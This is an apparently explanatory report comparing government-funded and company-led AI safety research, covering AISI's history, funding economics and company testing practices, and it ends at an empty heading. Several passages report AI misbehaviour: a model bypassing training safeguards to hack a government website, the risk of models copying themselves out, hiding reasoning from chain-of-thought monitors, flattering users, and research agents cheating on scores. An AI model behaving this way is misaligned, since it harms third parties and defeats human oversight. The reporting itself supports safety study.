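# Government-funded and industry-led AI safety research: whether both are needed and how such programmes are built

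## What public, company and joint safety programmes are

AI safety research aims to find, measure and prevent harm from AI systems, whether through deliberate misuse, accidents, or people losing control of a system. The companies that build AI do much of this research on their own products. Since 2023 governments have also set up testing institutes and grant programmes, some of them partly funded by companies and charities. Supporters think the public programmes do work that companies neglect or cannot credibly do on their own systems, while critics think they are an expensive duplicate of company research.

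The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. In 2026, for example, its safety researchers compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their makers' servers. Two recent open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag is useful for planning defences because it is roughly how long it takes for a skill that companies can safeguard in closed models to become available without those safeguards.

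Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. In one alignment failure, which came to light in September 2026, an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. An alignment researcher would try to find out what in the training produced that behaviour and how to train a model that does not do it. Building stronger safeguards around the training run is also safety research, but not alignment.

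A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the set keeps changing. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi's *AI #195* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new releases. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, acknowledges that people dispute the term. It also allowed the institute to look beyond frontier models to narrow, single-purpose systems with a high potential for harm.

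An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. AISI's hardest cyberattack test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI staff spent five months designing, building and securing the network. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours without human help. The simulated company had no human defenders, and the model ran without the safeguards that normally stop it from assisting in attacks, so the result does not predict how a guarded company would fare. AISI still called the result a lower bound on what the models can do, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did original security research of a kind AISI had not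 seen from models before.

Such a test has no pass mark. Under the founding paper, AISI does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release it.

### Who pays and who does the work

People who argue about "government" and "industry" research often don't separate who pays for the research from who carries it out. Taxpayers fund both a civil servant who tests an unreleased model and a professor with a public grant, but the civil servant may see things that a company would never show the professor, and the professor does not answer to a minister.

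| Who pays | Who does the research | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own staff | Anthropic's work on the safety of its Claude models |
| A government | Its own staff | AISI's evaluations |
| A government | Universities and other outside researchers | AISI's Challenge Fund |
| Governments, companies and foundations together | Outside researchers | The Alignment Project |

Anthropic's decision to delay its latest model is an example of company safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage of the model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. The Associated Press report, published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, does not suggest that anyone outside Anthropic ordered the delay. The company bears the cost and presumably could have decided otherwise.

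The Challenge Fund is a £5 million programme that offers researchers worldwide grants of up to £200,000 a project, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The US National Science Foundation, which describes itself in its *Super Intelligence* as a major federal funder, pays outside scientists for AI research, only part of which is about safety. The Alignment Project is a fund of over £15 million whose backers include British and Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

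AISI appears in three of the four rows because it tests models itself, pays others, and leads the pooled fund. An argument for or against AISI is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies which of these activities it concerns.

Programmes can also receive support in forms other than money. In October 2026, the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab and another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the work with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. At face value, the companies may contribute more than the taxpayer. But credits are worth their face value only to someone who would otherwise have bought that much model use, and they tie the research to the issuing company's models.

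Even AISI's own evaluations, which look like the purest case of government research, need access to models that only companies can give. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so its testing before release depends on companies' goodwill.

### From company teams to state institutes

Company teams came first. When the British government published AISI's founding paper in November 2023, few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and most evaluations took place inside the leading AI companies. Governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

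The public institute grew out of a small team that ministers had created that April. The team began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Markson, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, and took over the taskforce's researchers. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce, and it promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

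The United States was setting up its own AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, at the same time. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, lists the American institute as a partner. It also includes praise from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Praise on launch day is easy to give, but none of them treated a public testing body as a rival to their own teams.

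Both institutes then lost the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and directed it towards risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, but the department also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the remit, because the 2023 paper had included biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate.

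In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) said the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a more hopeful view, that the core mission continued under a new name.

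AISI began funding outside researchers after it had started testing. It opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, and the Alignment Project followed on 30 July with money from government, companies and philanthropies.

The American centre was renamed again in 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September, President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. Draft legislation from the House Science Committee (2026) in June would have required a different name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

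By the end of 2026 the US and British governments' approaches had diverged widely. CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to Associated Press figures published by WSOC-TV. The White House has relied on a voluntary accord in which leading companies agreed to work with independent auditors, as reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Britain's October budget put more money into public bodies, giving AISI an additional £120 million and setting aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. A month later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that already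 have similar institutes.

### Three claims about public programmes

The case for public funding starts with the claim that companies leave some safety research undone. AISI's founders said they would take up work that industry might underexplore. When the Alignment Project opened, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced" challenges of the time. He was launching a fund to address that shortage, so his statement alone is not enough to establish it.

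In a letter to Burnham in November 2026, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). This is good evidence that much research remains to be done, but weaker evidence that companies are neglecting it, because a hard problem can stay unsolved however much anyone spends. The case for public funding requires that there be useful research that companies would not otherwise fund and that public or pooled money would bring about.

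A separate claim is that public bodies can be more independent than a company judging its own product. In 2023 the British government promised that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework" and spoke of evaluations free from commercial pressure. It also argued that some tests concern national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

A testing body that needs a company's goodwill to see its models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Governments also have interests of their own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks. It also lists serving as industry's main point of contact in government, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and helping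 to secure American dominance of international standards. Staff with all of these duties may be free of a company's profit motive and still have reasons to prefer one finding over another.

An objection to both of these is that public copies of company programmes waste scarce money and people. The British government anticipated this in AISI's founding paper, where it promised to avoid duplication and concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not or did not take forward. Specialists are still scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI, call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They would rather AISI did not become a research funder, although it already funds research, at least on a small scale, through the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project.

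The independence claim and the waste objection conflict when an outside team repeats a company's test. The team repeats the test to check whether the company's result holds, just as an auditor re-adds columns that the client has already added. To show that this is wasteful, a critic has to show more than that a public body and a company do the same thing. The critic has to show that nobody learned anything from the second result, or that the same staff could have learned more elsewhere.

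### What counts as a similar initiative

Whether a government should run "similar initiatives" to those of companies depends on what "similar" means. Often people mean the same tasks, such as when a public team runs hacking tests on a model whose maker has already run its own. The worry about duplication and the argument for independent testing both apply most directly to this case.

Other proposals copy the form of a company laboratory, with a large permanent staff and its own technical facilities, but give it public tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre to support work such as standard-setting, export controls and checks on the reliability of advanced systems. It argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale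 and technical depth for all of this. Such a laboratory might compete with companies for staff even if it duplicated none of their research. AISI already recruits from the same pool, and its senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A government can also pursue the same goal as companies through different tasks. It can pay university researchers to work on questions that no product team has taken up, give away software that others need to run evaluations, or write standards. Burnham has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Duplication is a minor worry with standards, since a company can set rules for itself but has little authority over its rivals. However, AISI is not a regulator and cannot enforce its standards, so companies may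 ignore them.

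## Why companies pay for some safety research and not for other kinds

Whether companies pay for a piece of safety research depends largely on who gains from it. A company that makes its model safer may keep more customers, pay less compensation after accidents, or sell to a hospital that would not have trusted the old version. These are private benefits. The research may also help people who paid nothing for it, such as a rival that copies the published method or a bystander the model would otherwise have harmed. Economists call this kind of benefit a spillover.

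A company has a commercial reason to count the benefits of safety research to itself, but not the benefits to outsiders. It makes this calculation for each extra million dollars it might spend. Suppose the first $1m of attack testing saves the company $4m and saves outsiders another $4m. The second million saves each side $2m, and the third saves each side $0.8m. The company stops after the second million because the third would cost more than it saves the company. Society would still gain from the third million, which would prevent $1.6m of losses in total. A company can therefore spend heavily on a kind of research and still spend too little, so the size of its safety team does not show whether it spends enough.

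Published research is often a public good. One laboratory's use of a finding doesn't prevent others from using it, and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid for it. A company could keep a finding secret to preserve its commercial advantage, but then its rivals' models would go without the improvement.

### Five firms and three projects

An invented example shows how this affects what gets funded. Five firms make AI models, and each of three research projects costs $10m.

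| Project | Worth to the firms | Worth to the public | Who will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fewer false answers from one firm's chatbot | $15m to that firm | Not counted | The firm |
| B: a shared set of safety tests | $3m to each of the five | Not counted | A consortium |
| C: a way to detect that a model is evading human control | $1m to each of the five | $40m | A government |

The chatbot project costs the firm $10m and earns it $15m, so the firm would fund it without government help. If a government paid instead, the firm would save $10m and no extra research would be done, which is an extreme case of crowding out.

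No firm will pay for the shared tests by itself, because it would spend $10m to gain $3m. The tests are worth $15m to the five firms combined, so they all gain if each pays $2m. But a firm that stays out can still use the tests, so each would rather let the other four pay. If one firm stays out, the other four pay $2.5m each and still gain, but if two stay out, the remaining three pay about $3.3m each and lose money. The consortium therefore needs at least four members.

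The detection project needs public money even if all five firms form a consortium, because it costs $10m and is worth only $5m to them together. Its total value, including the public's share, is $45m. A government could pay the whole cost, or it could ask the firms for up to $1m each and pay the rest.

### Who gets hurt when the research is missing

For real projects, where these values aren't given, a good clue is who gets hurt if nobody does the research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm third parties, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. When a customer acts on a chatbot's bad advice, the accident is small and harms the customer. At the other extreme, a model still in testing might copy itself to outside servers and commit several major cybercrimes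 against people who never bought anything from the company. The OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website during training also harmed a third party, on a smaller scale.

Companies have a commercial reason to fund research on false answers. Chatbots that invent company policies annoy the businesses that pay for them, and unreliable models are hard to sell for core work in finance. Trout expects that a company that solved the problem would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals. Companies have also put a lot of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. This method makes a model both better behaved and more pleasant to use, so it is hard to separate safety spending from product spending.

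Research that protects the whole industry's reputation looks more like the shared tests. Trout compares the danger to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. If one AI developer caused a similar accident, customers could turn away from the others too. Each developer therefore benefits when its rivals are careful, and has a reason to let them pay for the research.

Research on rare disasters is most similar to the detection project. Cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in two thousand would be valuable, but a company that did so would have nothing to show its customers, because they would probably have seen no catastrophe either way. Most of the people it protected would not be its customers.

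In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One example is sexual imagery of a person made without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the price of the AI system does not reflect.

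Competition can make this worse. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. They add that governments which see AI as a strategic industry face a similar trade-off. This complicates the case for public funding, because a government racing other countries may also neglect research that could slow its own companies down. Bengio and colleagues explain why spending may fall short of what society needs, but they do not measure the shortfall.

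### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Tsoy assumes that the provider suffers neither loss directly.

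The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using the model. Next, each agency decides how much further safety training to do, and finally the agencies decide how much to sell. Everyone tries to make as much profit as possible at each step. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

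Here *a* is the cost that would remain if the model were perfectly trained, and *b* sets the extra cost of imperfect safety training. The amount of the agency's own safety data is *k*, and the amount of the provider's is *n*, which starts at 1 to allow for the model's existing safety. The exponent β sets how fast accidents become rarer as the data grows. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less relevant to travel bookings than the agency's. Each addition of data helps, but less than the one before.

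An agency buys data until the next unit would save less than it costs. This sets a target for the total amount of data, and the agency buys whatever the provider has not already supplied. If the provider supplies more, the agency buys less, but the total never falls.

An example with invented numbers shows why the provider may spend too little. Five agencies each have a target of 10 units. Agency data costs $1m a unit and provider data costs $0.5m. When ρ is one half, 25 units of provider data are worth 5 units to each agency. The industry's total cost is lowest, at $37m, when the provider supplies those 25 units, the first of which is free, and each agency adds 5 of its own.

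But the provider earns its money back only through the fees. If bargaining gives it half of what each agency gains from using the model, its profit is highest when it supplies 6.25 units. Those are worth 2.5 units to each agency, so each agency buys another 7.5. In this example, the industry now pays about $40m for the same level of safety, so the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without reducing it. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains alone. If the provider's training were good enough that agencies added none of their own, they would no longer make up the difference, and safety could fall short.

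The agencies have the opposite problem. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole the rivals' losses cancel much of it. From Tsoy's formulas, a small cut in costs is worth more to the agency that makes it than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their products are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. Each agency therefore invests more than would be best for the industry's total profit.

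That doesn't mean it invests too much for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that maximises what he calls market welfare, the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from the goods. With the same five agencies, investment falls slightly below that level when γ is 0.5 and rises above it when γ is 0.8. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Including it can raise or lower the best level of investment, because safer and cheaper products also sell in larger numbers, and some accidents happen however much training the model has had. More competition is not always better for safety, because adding agencies reduces each one's profits and lowers its own target.

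These results are theoretical, and Tsoy does not test them against companies' actual spending. The model assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI does not drive any of them out of business. Most importantly for public funding, it covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore gives some reason to expect travel agencies to pay for better chatbots, but no reason to expect anyone in the market to pay for research on AI systems that escape their developers' control.

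### Research that no one can be sure will work

Exploratory research is harder for a market to supply than improvements to an existing method. A researcher who looks for a completely new way to control AI systems may find nothing, and a successful result may be easy to copy. Trout argues that competing companies probably do too little of this work.

Companies may not pay for safety research even when it would save the industry more than it costs, for two reasons. The first is spillovers. Safety research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which spread to other companies more readily than buildings or machines do. The second is that a company must pay the full cost of developing a method up front, however much it will use the result. Suppose a new safety method costs $10m to develop and saves one cent on every question a model answers. A single company that answers two billion questions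 would save $20m, so it would develop the method. If five companies shared the same market equally, each would save only $4m, and none would develop the method alone, even if it could keep it secret.

Trout does not claim that all safety research is like this, and counts improvements to human-feedback training as ordinary refinement. But several areas are still young. AI control, for example, is the study of how to get useful work out of a model that its developers do not trust. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Some researchers want to replace today's methods with systems that have mathematical guarantees of safety, which would take breakthroughs. Nobody knows how much of this research will be necessary.

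Start-ups have a further reason to put off work on rare risks. A young company that is losing money may run out of cash next year if it falls behind, whereas a catastrophe that bankrupts it through lawsuits may never happen. Trout draws on economic models in which firms that mainly fear poor profits take less care than firms that mainly fear liability. He thinks that competing for customers and trying to survive both draw money away from this work.

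The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey does not measure what companies spend or show that the missing work is exploratory. Studies of other industries are also inconclusive. One found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as the theory would predict, but later work contradicted it. The research that AI companies publish and fund is better evidence than the survey or these studies.

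### The case for leaving it to companies

There are good reasons to expect companies to pay for safety research. Customers pay for reliability, and reliability covers more as products do more. A model that ignored its instructions was mostly a nuisance when chatbots only wrote text, but the same fault in an agent that can change a customer's files can destroy business records, so the company selling the agent has a strong reason to study it. Some alignment research that once looked like a public good may therefore become ordinary product development. Governments that miss this change could keep funding work that companies now want to do themselves.

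Munich Re, a large reinsurer, and several start-ups have also begun to insure against small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. An insurer that will lose money on a bad product has a reason to check it, and buyers can treat its willingness to insure the product as some evidence of quality. Trout thinks this makes it much harder to argue that such accidents reflect a serious market failure, and therefore harder to justify government intervention.

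Reputation and liability give companies other reasons to take care. Economists have found in theoretical work that a firm's reputation can partly make up for customers' inability to judge a product's safety, though less so as competition grows. AI companies are already subject to ordinary law on contracts, crime and civil wrongs, and they have future profits to lose. Anthropic, a leading developer, accepted a commercial cost for safety when it delayed its model by six weeks, but a single decision can't show how often this happens.

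Companies also know their own systems best. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used and what safety problems came up during development, and that much of this information stays private. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than any that outside researchers can use. A public funder might therefore pay for work on a fault that a company fixed last year, or for experiments on models too old to show the fault that matters now.

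Governments can misjudge risk even when the technology is familiar. Trout notes that the US National Flood Insurance Program has struggled to charge prices that match the risk, and that the government's terrorism insurance programme does not try to. With AI, officials also have to keep up with changes in the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computation when the model answers, which such rules may miss. A grant committee could make the same kind of mistake, and it would have no sales figures to check its judgement against. The public benefit of the detection project in the five-firm example is assumed to be $40m, but a real committee would have to guess the amount.

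Customer demand, reputation and legal liability give companies reasons to fund different kinds of safety research. Demand for reliable products supports work on faults that paying customers will notice. Concern for reputation also supports work on some harms to third parties, provided that people hear about the harm and can tell who was responsible. Liability gives companies a reason to act when a victim can prove what caused the harm and the company can pay damages. None of these incentives gives a company much reason to study a rare disaster that would mainly harm third parties.

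The argument from knowledge is about who should do the research, not who should pay for it. A government could fund a project and have company engineers carry it out, or arrange for outside researchers to use the company's models. Officials are most likely to choose badly when funding exploratory research, where private demand is weakest. That risk is a reason to spread money over several approaches and stop funding the ones that fail, but it does not make companies more willing to pay.

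### Liability, mandates and insurance

Besides giving grants, a government can change what companies stand to gain or lose, so that more research becomes worth their money. Liability does this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose that the $40m public benefit of the detection project comes entirely from preventing accidents, and that courts would charge each of the five firms for a fifth of that harm. The project would then be worth $9m to each firm: the original $1m plus $8m in avoided damages. No firm would profit from spending $10m alone, but a consortium of all five would gain $45m for $10m. The project would no longer need public money, but the firms would have to cooperate to fund it.

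Real courts would find it harder to divide the harm. Victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and the developer, the company that built the application and the user may all share responsibility. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle these cases. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so damages beyond that point give it no further reason to be careful. Trout judged that the largest technology companies could survive an unexpected $20 billion claim but that several AI start-ups probably could not. Those estimates used company finances from mid-2025, which are now out of date.

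The effect of a new law on safety spending also depends on whether it adds liability or just moves it. In Tsoy's model, shifting part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes nothing except the access fee, which goes up to cover it. Additional liability for the provider increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost can reduce profits so much that safety spending falls.

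A mandate is more direct, since a government can require every AI model to reach a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, this never reduces investment in safety as long as the companies stay in the market, but a very strict standard might lead agencies to give up AI or the provider to leave. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption because evaluators still struggle to predict how a system will behave after release. A standard also works best when people already know how to meet it, because requiring a scientific discovery doesn't ensure that anyone will make it.

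Trout proposes a different kind of mandate, which would require the few companies at the frontier to buy insurance against specified catastrophes. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more in cover. The policies would have to include attacks on critical infrastructure and biological and chemical harm, which insurers would normally prefer to exclude. Companies could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, because they would still be judging their own risks.

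Trout has talked to insurers and expects that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover at a high price, but would mostly refuse to go much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the companies failed to agree, he would have the government make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

Either way, a single insurer would probably cover all the leading developers. This matters for research because a developer that pays for a safety method loses out when the method spreads to another developer, whereas an insurer that covers both saves money on both. The mutual would in effect be the consortium from the five-firm example, with membership required by law. American car insurers already do something similar voluntarily by jointly funding an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes,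 although Trout concedes that insurers seldom cooperate this well.

The liability rule would affect how much research the insurer did. Under a negligence rule, a company usually avoids paying if it followed normal industry practice. Better safety methods could raise that standard and expose the insurer's customers to more claims, so a sole insurer might prefer not to develop them. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, so he has a professional interest in the idea, though he states that his employer did not fund the paper.

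Even a well-designed insurance scheme would leave gaps. Companies cannot insure themselves against harm they cause on purpose, and an insurer has little reason to prevent losses above the limit of its policies. An insurer would probably support research on controlling untrustworthy agents or testing for dangerous capabilities, since both could reduce claims from the models it covers. It would not pay for research on a speculative new way of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products. Trout still calls public grants "essential" for exploratory research and presents the insurance mandate as a complement to them.

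## What companies' own and shared safety programmes do

Safety work inside a large AI company ranges from basic research to deciding whether to withdraw a faulty model. Five companies described theirs in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. OpenAI listed teams that study what happens inside a model, test for dangerous skills and try to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes. Anthropic listed similar teams. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described a Safety Center that mainly protects current products, for example by blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

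The institute also asked how many technical staff worked in these teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, based on a rough estimate of company staffing, that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Companies could publish headcounts to show how many people do this work, but the figures would not show how much computing power or influence those people have.

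### From a test to a repair

Before releasing a model, a company's staff test what harm people could do with it. The public version refuses many harmful requests, which can hide its abilities, so OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. A stricter method is to retrain the model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking with gpt-oss, because anyone can download and retrain that model. It did not do this with GPT-5.5, which it keeps on its own platform.

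The company then publishes a system card, a safety report that comes with the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their reports include. Google DeepMind made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests and did not mention these changes in the summary it published with the model.

Testing a model just before public release can guard against malicious customers but come too late to prevent harm during internal use. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work after many teams in the company had started using the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a future model good at hacking could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while only staff are using it. OpenAI now has another AI model read the full records of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alert staff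 to suspicious actions.

The quickest way to act on a finding is to go back to the previous version of the model. OpenAI did this in 2025 after it found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much. Other findings change how a company tests its next model. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted targets, so a model must either fail or break the rules. Anthropic also found that its newer models showed less of the biased reasoning it had investigated. It thinks changes to training explain the improvement, but calls this a hypothesis.

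### What only insiders have

Company staff can study unreleased models, compare versions from different stages of training, and look up exactly what the training rewarded. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers read this working for signs of bad behaviour, but if training rewards working that looks good, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the working had become harder to monitor. An outsider with only the finished model would have struggled to discover the mistake and can't easily check OpenAI's conclusion.

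Companies also have the computing power for large experiments and can apply a fix themselves. A university researcher who finds a fault has to persuade the company to act, though the company's own safety staff may also have to persuade its leaders. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

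### An experiment with automated researchers

Some safety research needs few of these advantages. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described AI agents that look for ways to fix misbehaviour in other models. They built the agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 during a fellowship programme at the company, but ran the main experiment on small models that anyone can download. It covered ten alignment failures:

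| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that comes with a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or other data |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Tells a lie under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
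| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident about things it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and five others then spent up to 48 hours looking for a fix. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results and code. Another copy of Claude checked each method in advance and rejected any that used test questions or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

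The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three-quarters of the gap to 1.0. The agents worked on three to five tests for each failure, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not score well by mastering one test and ignoring another.

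The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tried on larger models still worked at up to 4.7 times the original size.

The methods probably made the model worse at following precise instructions. All ten reported methods lowered its score on this skill, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of those drops could be due to chance, but chance is a less convincing explanation for all ten. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general skills, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

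The agents also outdid human researchers, though the comparison was uneven. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising methods. The participants submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the participants could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods and kept the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the skills check and scored above zero, which is unsurprising for untested first drafts.

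For these reasons, Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. In this arrangement, people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic also reported that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

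Human guidance did not help the agents either, as thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents needed monitoring because they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

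A university could repeat most of this. Anthropic has released the software, and each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for two days would cost less than $1,000, plus the price of the chips. A further test needed a company, because Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, before it had been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. About 60 hours of this work closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The 65% may be too high, because the agents had been working to improve their results on the same kind of audit that produced it.

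The agents can only improve what someone can already measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test. If finding fixes becomes cheap, public money will be better spent on research into those failures than on paying people to search for fixes to familiar ones.

### What companies publish

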